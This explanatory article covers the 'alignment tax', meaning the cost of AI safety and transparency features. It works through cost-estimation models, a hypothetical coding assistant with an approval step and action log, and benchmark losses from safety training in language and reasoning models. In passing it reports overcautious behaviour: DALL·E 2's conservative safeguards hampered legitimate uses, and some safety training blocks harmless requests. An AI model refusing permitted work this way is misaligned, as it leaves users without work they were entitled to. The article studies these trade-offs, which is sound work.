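# The alignment tax: what safety and transparency features cost, and whether users' trust repays it

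## What an alignment tax is and what has to be decided

An alignment tax, also called a safety tax, is any extra burden of making a system safe or aligned, compared with building the same system without that effort. Roughly, a system is aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want. The burden can include money, staff time, computing, a later release, or a product that does some things worse. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, but the idea also applies to ordinary software, where a confirmation box takes effort to build and to use.

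The usual business case for accepting an alignment tax is that users will trust the safer product more, and so will use it more or pay more for it. Judging that case requires figures for the size of the tax and evidence about users' trust, and both are easy to get wrong if the terms are loosely defined.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the name. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists as further reading "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", a page published in February 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities rather than a single skill.) Yudkowsky proposed a claim precise enough for readers to vote on. It compares two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing resources. The responsible project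 hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The reckless one cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky's claim is that the responsible project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that must be done one after another, so adding staff alone cannot shorten it.

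Under the "whichever is less" condition, the proposition requires one extra year if the reckless project takes two years. If the reckless project takes ten, half as much again would be five years, so the proposition requires only two extra years. The two limits are equal when the reckless project takes four years.

Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy with other engineering. A space probe needs unusually thorough checking because nobody can repair it after launch, and NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at, by his account, 100 times the cost per line. He attributed the extra time to additional modules, longer chains of approval, deeper testing, and quick solutions that the team has to reject. These arguments make some delay plausible, but they do not establish the 50% figure, which is his own judgement. A space probe is also a poor comparison for a filter on a chat product,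 which its maker can patch the next day.

The name came two years later. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the first recorded use was in a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano in August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He meant the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and the most capable AI he could otherwise have. The researcher Rohin Shah defined the tax more broadly, as "extra technical cost for safety", in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), the post that shared the talk.

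Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They ran the same tests with and without an alignment intervention to see whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. Technical papers have often kept this narrow sense. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines the tax as worse results on other language tasks after training that makes people prefer a model's answers. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a logic puzzle about executives' parking spaces, where catering to human preferences can impair a model's handling of a conversation with several turns.

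So two people can quote an alignment tax and mean different things. Yudkowsky's proposition concerns only time, while the test scores concern only quality. A model whose test scores show no tax may still have taken its maker an extra year to build.

### Three kinds of tax, and two extremes

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted the costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023. He started from the term's general meaning, which is any additional cost of aligning a system.

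A performance tax is the part of the alignment tax that makes results worse on tasks users want done. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. He also proposed expressing such losses as the amount of extra computing needed to offset them.

A development tax is the extra staff time, computing and money needed to build a safety feature. One example is paying people to compare a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Leike guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions, was roughly 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.

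A time-to-deployment tax is the extra calendar time before release, when a developer further trains and tests a finished model that could already be earning money. Leike estimated that this process took about nine months for GPT-3 and three months by the time he wrote.

He cares about all three because they affect adoption. If a safer model does worse at something customers value, they can move to a rival's equally capable but less aligned model. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Taxes discourage safety work even without a rival, because customers pay less for a weaker product and each day of delay loses revenue. The post's evidence that customers actually leave is weak. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety measures than DALL·E 2 and saw wider adoption, but Leike pointed out that the products also differed in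 other ways.

Two of the alignment taxes that matter most in everyday software meet the general definition but do not fit neatly under Leike's three headings, so a tally limited to those headings could easily miss them. A filter that checks every request costs money for as long as the product runs, even after development ends. A confirmation box takes up the user's attention without reducing the system's abilities.

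At one extreme, the tax is zero and the safe version does everything the unsafe version does at no extra cost, so nobody has a reason to ship the unsafe one. At the other extreme, the tax is so high that the safe system is useless, and the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. Nearly every real decision falls between these extremes. (A few fall outside the range because the safer option is also cheaper, faster or better for users; this is a negative tax.) Christiano saw two ways of dealing with a tax in the middle. People can be brought to accept it, by persuasion or by agreements that also bind competitors, or researchers can reduce it.

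### Why every figure depends on the baseline

An alignment tax can only be measured against a baseline, the version without the feature. An experiment by Askell and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. Their alignment technique was just a prompt containing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of different sizes, each with and without the prompt. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models do significantly worse, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size.

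The same 4,600-word prompt was therefore a tax or a bonus depending on the model and the test. On Lambada, changing how the researchers formatted the questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did, so comparing a safe model tested in one format with an unsafe model tested in another would mostly measure the effect of the format. A prompt of that length also uses computing and memory each time the model answers, which accuracy scores don't measure.

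InstructGPT's alignment tax was positive or negative depending on the measure. On standard benchmarks, OpenAI at first found that it did worse than GPT-3 at question answering and translation, but people who compared the two models' answers clearly preferred InstructGPT's. Leike's post reports that people on average preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, although GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it. Base models like GPT-3 continue a text and are not trained to be helpful, so the unaligned baseline was hardly a product for most customers. Leike added that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

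A comparison can also miss part of the alignment tax if its baseline model has already had some alignment training. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* compares its models with one already trained on example answers. That baseline is sensible for studying the next round of training, but the comparison leaves out any gains or losses from the earlier round, so it doesn't measure the total alignment tax.

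For a product decision, the most useful baseline is generally the product the maker would otherwise ship. Measured against that baseline, the tax excludes work that would have happened anyway. For example, if engineers need a record of errors to fix bugs, the tax includes only the effort of making that record readable to users.

### Safety features and transparency features

A safety feature is a part of a product meant to prevent harm. Examples include a model declining a request, filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs, approval steps that wait for a person's consent, and memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a common class of errors in how programs use memory. A transparency feature shows users or outsiders what the product is or does, such as a label on AI-generated text, an explanation of an answer, a log of actions or a published test report.

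Some features both prevent harm and inform the user. An approval step has to show the user the command awaiting approval, but it still counts as a safety feature because its purpose is to stop the harm. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it lets the user find out what happened and perhaps undo it.

A feature's visibility affects how it could earn users' trust. Users see an approval step every day and may form an opinion of it within an hour. Few know which language a program is written in, so a memory-safe language can increase their trust only slowly, as they experience fewer failures, or if the maker tells them about it.

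### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean an opinion, a habit or a quality of the thing trusted. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated machinery, separates these meanings. It defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For a software product, this means a user's belief that the system will serve them well when they cannot check it.

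Reliance is what people do, regardless of what they say they believe. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on something they don't fully trust, as when a programmer with a deadline accepts code that they half suspect is wrong. A survey showing that trust has risen is therefore weak evidence that people will use the product more, and heavy use is also weak evidence of trust.

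A system's trustworthiness is how capable and reliable it really is, and people's trust is calibrated when it matches that. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its abilities justify. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to leave good tools unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

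For this reason Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This matters when judging whether trust can make up for an alignment tax, because a feature that raises trust in a system that does not merit it improves survey results while making users less safe. Trust is also easy to raise by irrelevant means. The review cites an online survey of over 1,400 people in which websites gained credibility from details such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Users also need to match their trust to the specific task. A user might be right to let a coding tool rename variables unwatched but wrong to let it alter a customer database.

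The review describes one trade-off that is an alignment tax. The best-performing automation sometimes depends on algorithms that users find very hard to understand. A simpler, less capable system may then do better overall, because people can tell when to rely on it. Its maker would be giving up some performance for transparency. Lee and See left open how often this is worthwhile. Their evidence comes from autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery, well before today's language models, so their definitions are more likely to apply to these models than their measurements are.

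### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month, which brings in $24 million a year. The assistant writes code and runs commands on subscribers' computers to install packages, move files and change databases. Most of these commands are harmless, but a few could destroy a week's work or send a password to a stranger.

The company is considering two features and could build either one alone. The first is a safety feature, an approval step in which the assistant shows the subscriber any risky command and waits for them to agree before running it. The second is a transparency feature, a readable log of every action the assistant takes, which the subscriber can open at any time.

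The baseline is the present product, which runs every command without asking. The approval step slows users down compared with that product. It would save them time compared with an assistant that only suggests commands for users to copy and run by hand, so its tax on their time would be negative under that baseline. A rival might well use the first comparison in its advertising, and the company might well use the second.

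The possible repayment can be measured on the same scale. In this invented case, one per cent of subscribers is 1,000 people, who bring in $240,000 a year. A feature that costs $240,000 a year in total therefore has to keep about 1,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left, ignoring the cost of serving them and any harm the feature prevents. It is hard to estimate how many it would keep.

The company has to answer these questions in order, since the last one needs the results of all the others:

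1. How much extra staff time, computing and money will it take to build the feature?
2. Does the assistant get worse at the work subscribers want from it?
3. What does the safeguard cost to run, and how many harmless requests will it block?
4. How much of the subscribers' time and attention does it use up?
5. How long will it delay the release?
6. Do subscribers trust the assistant more because of the feature, and is the added trust deserved?
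7. Does any change in trust show in what people use and what they will pay for?
8. Do the trust gained and the harm avoided outweigh the costs?

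## Estimating the extra development work

The coding-assistant company first needs to estimate the development tax, the cost of building the feature. If its team has built something similar, it can look up what it spent last time. Otherwise, it needs another way to turn a requirement, such as asking before running a risky command, into months of work. Software engineers have used cost models for this since the 1980s, but the models cover security (protection against attackers) much better than other kinds of safety.

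### How a cost model prices a requirement

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, in 1981. According to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016), he had 63 data points, gathered partly from projects at the aerospace company TRW and partly from software engineering courses. The version from 2000, COCOMO II, has this form:

effort = A × size^E × (M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₇)

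Effort is measured in person-months of 152 working hours, and size in thousands of lines of code. A is a constant fitted to past projects. The exponent E controls how fast effort grows with size and depends on five traits of the whole project, such as how well the team works together and how familiar the type of product is. If E is 1.1, doubling the size multiplies the effort by about 2.14.

Each M is an effort multiplier for one feature of the product, the staff or the tools. An average rating has a multiplier of 1, and a multiplier of 1.10 adds 10% to the effort. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (2016) states that multipliers change effort linearly, while the five project traits change it exponentially. A multiplier therefore adds the same percentage to a small project as to a large one.

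Researchers account for a security requirement by adding one more multiplier to the effort estimate. A multiplier of 1.3 means the project takes 30% more effort than it would with ordinary security. Security also adds code, such as login checks and encryption, which belongs in the size term. *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) separates this code from the multiplier, which covers working practices such as threat modelling (working out in advance how attackers might misuse the software) and penetration testing (having outsiders try to break in). An estimator who applies only the multiplier therefore leaves out the new code.

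The extra work also depends on how much of the code the multiplier applies to. *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (Boehm, Colbert and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with made-up multipliers. An application has a million lines of code, plus 10,000 lines of "trusted" code that handles security. A security multiplier of 2 applies only to the trusted code. With size in thousands of lines, A at 2.94 and an exponent of 1, the whole system takes 2.94 × (10 × 2 + 1,000), or about 2,999 person-months. The application alone would take 2,940, so security adds 2%. If the multiplier applied to every line, the total would be about 5,939 person-months. Keeping the sensitive code small and separate can save more work than any refinement of the multiplier.

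### What the published multipliers rest on

*Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) compares five published approaches. The figures in the table are multipliers, except in the last row, where the figure is added to the size of the software.

| Approach | First raised security level | Highest level | Basis | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II security extension (2003) | 1.27 | 1.75 | Expert opinion | None |
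| COSECMO (2008) | 1.2 to 1.8 | 8.8 to 32 | Expert opinion, with two inputs from a company | None |
| Weapon systems model (2014) | 1.87 | 1.87 (only one raised level) | Expert opinion and 73 data points | Cross-validation |
| Secure operating system model (2015) | 1.25 to 1.5 | 3.0 to 3.75 | Expert opinion | Case study |
| Function point extension (2010) | Size grows by up to 5% | Size grows by up to 5% | Practices from a survey of developers | None |

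COSECMO extends COCOMO II to secure systems. Its levels follow the evaluation assurance levels (EAL 1 to EAL 7) of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. In this model, development takes 20 to 80% more effort at EAL 3, a moderate level, 50 to 200% more at EAL 4, and 781 to 3,125% more at EAL 7. At the top of the EAL 7 range, a project of 40 person-months could grow to almost 1,300.

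Both ends of COSECMO's range grow by a factor of 2.5 at every step from EAL 3 to EAL 7. Real project records would hardly be so regular, so the top figures look extrapolated from the lower levels and are poor evidence of what any project has spent. The scale also fits most software poorly, because the Common Criteria certify finished products and do not describe secure development in general.

The weapon systems model has the best evidence of the five, since its makers cross-validated it by fitting it to some of the data and checking it against the rest. But weapon systems differ greatly from a coding assistant. Boehm and Venson concluded in 2020 that nobody had properly validated any of the models with industry data. Older estimates disagreed even more. The 2004 presentation by Boehm and colleagues lists a 1988 estimate that very highly secure software costs eight times as much, a factor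 of 3.43 from a commercial model of the 1990s, and a 2002 report that security work had lowered a system's overall cost.

To improve the estimates, Elaine Venson, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, invited 808 members of a LinkedIn group on software security to take a survey for *The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (Venson, 2019). She received 110 complete responses. In new development, the median project spent 20% of its total effort on security, equivalent to adding 25% to the other work. More than 40% of the projects had not fully planned their security practices, and one respondent complained that colleagues treated security as something to add after the programming was finished, which delayed the project "a lot".

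The 20% figure is a useful check on the multipliers, but it probably overstates the tax for an ordinary product. People who join a security group are likely to work where security matters more than usual, and only about one in seven of those invited completed the survey. The figure also counts all security work, including habits a competent team would keep anyway. The most common practice was following secure coding standards, which 54% of respondents did daily.

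In September 2020 Boehm and Venson ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then estimate again. Seventeen people took part in the first round and 14 in the second. They estimated how much more effort the most rigorous security practices take than the least rigorous. The median answers were 1.5 times for requirements and design, 1.4 for coding and tools, and 1.75 for testing and review. Multiplying the medians gives 3.675, while multiplying the averages gives more than 10 because a few participants gave very high answers. The experts also expected security features to enlarge the software, by a median of 10% at the first raised level and 67.5% at the highest. If effort grows in proportion to size (an exponent of 1), the 3.675 multiplier and the 67.5% increase in size together imply about six times the effort.

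These participants averaged about 11 years' experience in the field and still disagreed widely, so a single multiplier is best read as the middle of a broad range. The next step was to use records from real projects. *Reducing Total Ownership Cost (TOC) and Schedule* (Boehm, Behnamghader and colleagues, 2021) reported that Venson was collecting data on effort, size and security from companies in Brazil. Her research became a dissertation in 2021 and then a journal article, *The effects of required security on software development effort* (Venson, Clark and Boehm, 2024). The work aimed to fit a multiplier to project records, and such a multiplier deserves more weight than the panel's medians.

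Even a well-fitted multiplier goes out of date. Boehm CSSE, the non-profit centre that now maintains COCOMO, pointed out in its *GSAW Evening Session* (2024) that nobody had recalibrated the model to new data for 24 years. The planned successor, COCOMO III, includes required security as a standard multiplier. The centre also proposed treating three years' experience with a programming language as average, up from one year in COCOMO II. A company with records of its own past projects should adjust the model to them before relying on the published values.

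### When the safer option takes less work

A memory-safe programming language is a safety feature that can make the development tax negative. Google's Android developers write much of their new code in one such language, Rust, instead of C or C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's engineers. The engineers rolled back (withdrew after accepting) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review by colleagues and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Android's Rust code had an estimated 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for its C and C++ code.

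This is because Rust catches mistakes earlier. Its compiler, which turns written code into a program a computer can run, rejects most code that could use memory after giving it up. Rust programs also normally check, as they run, that they stay inside the bounds of an array (a numbered list in memory). Many serious flaws come from a missing check of this kind. Boehm and Venson cite an analysis of vulnerabilities reported in the United States in which 93% of buffer errors, where a program goes past the end of its allotted memory, involved a single condition, typically a failure to check array bounds.

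A programmer who makes such a mistake in Rust often finds out immediately. In C++, a reviewer may catch the mistake and send the change back, or it may reach the finished product. Rolling back the change can then require more review, a new build and an investigation, and can delay other teams.

This account is plausible, but the two groups of changes could differ in other ways. Differences between the developers are the easiest to rule out, since many of them contribute in both languages. But Vander Stoep did not compare each engineer's Rust work with their own C++ work, and engineers who take up a new language may be more careful or more skilled. Review times shifted markedly in Rust's favour between 2023 and 2024, which he tentatively attributed to growing expertise. A team new to Rust will therefore probably see a smaller gain at first, and possibly a loss.

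A more serious problem is that Vander Stoep matched changes by size, but not by the age of the code they altered. A C++ change may have to fit around old code that nobody fully understands, while much of the Rust code is only a few years old. Old code could cause rollbacks in any language, so some of the fourfold difference may have little to do with Rust. Researchers and attackers have also had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code.

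The Rust figure of 0.2 flaws per million lines is based on only one flaw in about 5 million lines, and the developers fixed that flaw before public release. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true expected number as high as 5.6, or about 1.1 per million lines. That is still some 900 times fewer than in C and C++. If, in addition, only a tenth of the Rust flaws have been found so far, the difference is still about 90-fold. The exact ratio is uncertain, but chance and undiscovered flaws would not easily account for such a large reduction.

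The savings in work are less certain than the reduction in flaws. Review is only part of development, so if it took a tenth of a team's effort, cutting it by 25% would save 2.5% of the total. Vander Stoep gives no hours for the rollbacks avoided, and his comparison leaves out what Google spent on adopting Rust, including training and tools. Rust also didn't replace Android's other protections. The one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks, and a separate safeguard in Android's memory system had already made it impossible to exploit. The data support the claim that an experienced team can write new code in Rust at no extra cost, and probably more cheaply, but they don't show that rewriting an old product in Rust would save enough to cover its cost.

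### AI training and documents

COCOMO suits AI models poorly because much of the work goes into data and training runs and little into lines of code. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3's development did, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.05 to 1.2. This is an insider's rough figure for a model released in early 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The percentage also depends on the cost of the base model, since the same spending on human feedback is a smaller share of a more expensive model. Much of that spending is not an alignment tax for a developer who would have trained the model to follow instructions anyway.

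AI also changes the cost of writing ordinary software. Clark (2024), in *Evolution of Software Cost Estimating*, listed ways AI assistance could lower costs, such as quicker code review and suggestions for test cases. AI assistance could also raise costs if developers introduce bugs by accepting suggestions they don't understand. He didn't quantify either effect, and coding agents have improved greatly since his talk.

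Suppose agents cut the ordinary work on a project from 40 person-months to 20, but people still have to spend 12 checking a safety feature. The tax is still 12 person-months, but the multiplier rises from 1.3 to 1.6. A company that uses agents heavily should estimate the human checking directly, since a percentage from older projects could underestimate it.

Transparency features are often mostly writing. COCOMO II has a multiplier for documentation, but the plan for COCOMO III drops it. Counting the hours directly is simpler. Boehm and colleagues suggested this in 2004 for tasks outside programming, giving the example of a training class, which takes 10 to 20 hours to prepare for each hour taught. For a published test report, the maker can add up the hours spent on running the tests, writing, checking and legal review, then multiply the total by the number of updates needed each year.

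Documents that the law requires belong to the baseline. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. For a maker that must comply to sell its product, the tax is only the cost of going beyond the legal minimum, such as turning a technical file into something customers can read. If lawmakers change the scope or starting date of a duty, the baseline changes and the company has to redo the estimate.

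### Pricing the two features

Suppose the invented coding-assistant company is about to rebuild the part of its product that runs commands, which would take 40 person-months without the approval step. It decides that the approval step calls for a security multiplier of 1.3, close to the 1.27 in the COCOMO II extension. The work grows to 52 person-months, so the tax is 12 person-months, or $180,000 at $15,000 per person-month.

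Because the multiplier is uncertain, so is the cost. COSECMO's range for a moderate level, 1.2 to 1.8, gives 8 to 32 extra person-months, or $120,000 to $480,000. The $180,000 figure also assumes that the 40-person-month base includes the code for the approval step. If it doesn't, and that code would make the software 10% larger, the base rises to 44 person-months (with an exponent of 1), the total to 57.2 person-months, and the tax to $258,000.

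The extra work for the readable log is easier to count than to model. Suppose the log takes 5 person-months to build, but engineers would spend 2 of those on recording errors anyway. The alignment tax is then 3 person-months, or $45,000 at $15,000 per person-month.

A common error is to count only the first release. ICEAA's *Advancing Cyber Cost Estimating* (2024), a presentation at a cost estimators' conference, divides security work into development and sustainment, the work of keeping a product going after release. Participants at a 2003 workshop for the US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar concern, that pure software models leave out training, licences and later maintenance. In the example, someone has to decide whether each new kind of command is risky. If that takes 2 person-months a year for three years, the approval step's total rises from 12 person-months to 18, or $270,000.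 (The computing that the feature uses every time it runs is a separate cost.)

Estimators also count ordinary quality work as safety work. Boehm and colleagues warned in 2004 that a security multiplier overlaps with COCOMO II's existing multipliers for reliability and documentation, so applying them all in full counts some work twice. The company may want this part of its product to be more reliable than average even without an approval step. The COCOMO III material gives high required reliability a multiplier of 1.10, which would raise the base from 40 to 44 person-months. If the 1.3 multiplier already includes that reliability work, the total stays at 52 and the approval step accounts for only 8 of the 12 extra person-months.

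The opposite mistake is to ignore the repairs that safety work avoids. Venson's presentation cites a 2002 review which found that a severe problem is often 100 times more expensive to find and fix after delivery than during requirements and design, but that the factor is only about two for problems that are not severe. Applying the factor of 100 to every bug would make almost any safety work look profitable. The evidence for security is also indirect, since the claimed savings rest on an analogy with studies of ordinary software defects, as Boehm and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 report.

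A better estimate uses the company's repair records. COCOMO III's planned defect model multiplies the shares of defects that escape automated analysis, human review and testing. If each stage catches half of the defects that reach it, 12.5 of every 100 defects reach users. If better automated checks catch 90% at the first stage, only 2.5 do. The company can then multiply the difference by its usual cost of repairing a defect after release.

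Suppose this calculation shows that the approval step and the extra testing behind it save 1 person-month of repairs a year. The tax over three years then falls from 18 person-months to 15, which cost $225,000, or $75,000 a year. That equals the annual revenue from about 313 subscribers.

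## Measuring capability lost in safety training

A company can find the cost of building a safety feature in its accounts, but to measure a performance tax it has to test the same model with and without the safety work. Researchers have made many such comparisons for language models. The results range from a loss of about half the model's reasoning score to small gains, depending largely on how the researchers trained the model and what they compared it with.

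### How safety training can weaken other skills

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

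Safety training uses the same methods with different examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most improves its answers to the current examples, which is calculated using the gradient. The same parameters also support translation, arithmetic and other skills, and an ordinary safety update isn't calculated to preserve them. A change that makes refusals more likely can therefore make the model worse at arithmetic, and it may stay worse unless later training includes arithmetic. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this interference as one of several causes of the alignment tax. Poorly chosen examples and badly adjusted refusals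 can also lower scores.

### Comparing scores before and after

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

performance tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The scores from before and after safety training must come from the same tasks, prompts and marking. If a model solves 80% of tasks before the training and 76% after it, the tax is 4 percentage points. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this calculation to the average score over a set of benchmarks (standard tests), none of which overlap with the alignment training. Any overlap would mix skills gained in that training with the losses being measured.

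In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the alignment tax to zero whenever the score rises, so their definition counts only losses. For a product decision, it is better to allow negative values so that gains are counted too.

An average can also hide a serious failure. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the effects of preference training on three tasks, repeated with eight random starting points. The model's score fell by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on producing JSON (a structured data format) and 30.16 on routing. The average loss of about 11 points is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. A customer who uses the model only for extraction would hardly notice the change, while one who uses it for routing would probably have to stop.

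Even on a single test, subtracting one score from the other gives only the net change. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares raw models with their finished versions on each test item. Of 121,305 items, the finished version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lost 14.5% that the raw model had answered correctly and gained 2.9% that it had got wrong, a net loss of 11.6 points. In all six model families, between 1.4 and 5 times as many items were lost as gained. Most of the lost items were ones the raw model had only just got right.

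Matching items in this way also makes small losses easier to tell from chance. Suppose the invented coding-assistant company tries 1,000 programming tasks on each version of its model, and the number solved falls from 800 to 760 after safety training. With a different set of 1,000 tasks for each version, the 4-point loss would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points at the 95% level. With the same tasks for both, the margin would be about 1.7 points if the safety-trained version failed 60 tasks the original had solved and solved 20 the original had failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

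### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

OpenAI found clear losses in capability when it first trained GPT-3 on human feedback. To counter these losses, it included some pretraining text during reinforcement learning, so that the updates would also help preserve the model's old skills. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tests.

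| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Mixing in the old text recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on the other two tests. The recovery looks much weaker when the prompt has no worked examples. Without them, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and rose back only to 15.23, recovering about 15% of the loss. Anyone citing these results should therefore state which prompts were used.

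With the amount of pretraining text OpenAI chose, the repair doubled the time this stage of training took, so the company in effect exchanged some performance tax for a development tax. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the normal penalty didn't undo the losses.

Another remedy, model averaging, needs almost no extra training. The developer averages each parameter's values from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. They judged averaging the best remedy they tried.

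Averaging can also undo some of the safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Safety training had cut the model's score for following instructions from 67.28 to 57.12 and raised its score for resisting harmful requests from 56.59 to 97.27. Averaging brought the first score back up to 63.96 but lowered the second to 77.34, so it recovered about two-thirds of the lost ability and gave up about half of the added safety. Mixing in 10,000 general examples did worse on both measures, so a repair that worked well for InstructGPT may fail with another model and other data.

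### The larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and safety training can disrupt this reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions, with five passes through the set. In one version, every example had the same brief thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the examples came from a dataset called SafeChain and showed long reasoning before the answer. The researchers then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

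| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on the brief refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.91 points. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. One plausible explanation for the larger loss is that the thousand brief refusals, which contained hardly any reasoning, taught the model to reason less about everything.

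Results on two other models suggest that a gain in safety doesn't come with a fixed loss of capability. On LIMO-32B, training on SafeChain lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 49.49% to 41.41% without improving safety, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model, the same data lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, though harmful answers fell only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came originally from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a model loses less when the training text resembles its own writing.

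Later work supports the explanation about style. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the brief-refusal data in the model's own style raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the original data. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further and has the model generate its own safety examples. A developer who finds a large tax should therefore check the training examples before concluding that safety training has to reduce capability that much.

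### Training methods that protect other skills

Gradient projection removes the part of a safety update that would interfere with a model's general skills. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and a safety update would change the first by 3 and the second by 4. If the model's general skills depended only on the first parameter, projection would change only the second. Real models have billions of parameters, and each skill depends on a combination of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate the important combinations from 100 to 200 examples of each skill, then remove the part of every safety update that would disturb them.

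The projection method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 10,000 safety examples. Ordinary safety training on example answers reduced Qwen's score for following instructions from 64.33 to 57.30. With projection, the score was 63.03, which recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The method gave up only about 7% of the gain in resisting harmful requests. In Llama, it recovered less than a third of the loss in following instructions. It also recovered almost none of Qwen's 8-point loss on questions with deliberately altered wording. Training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for the ordinary method.

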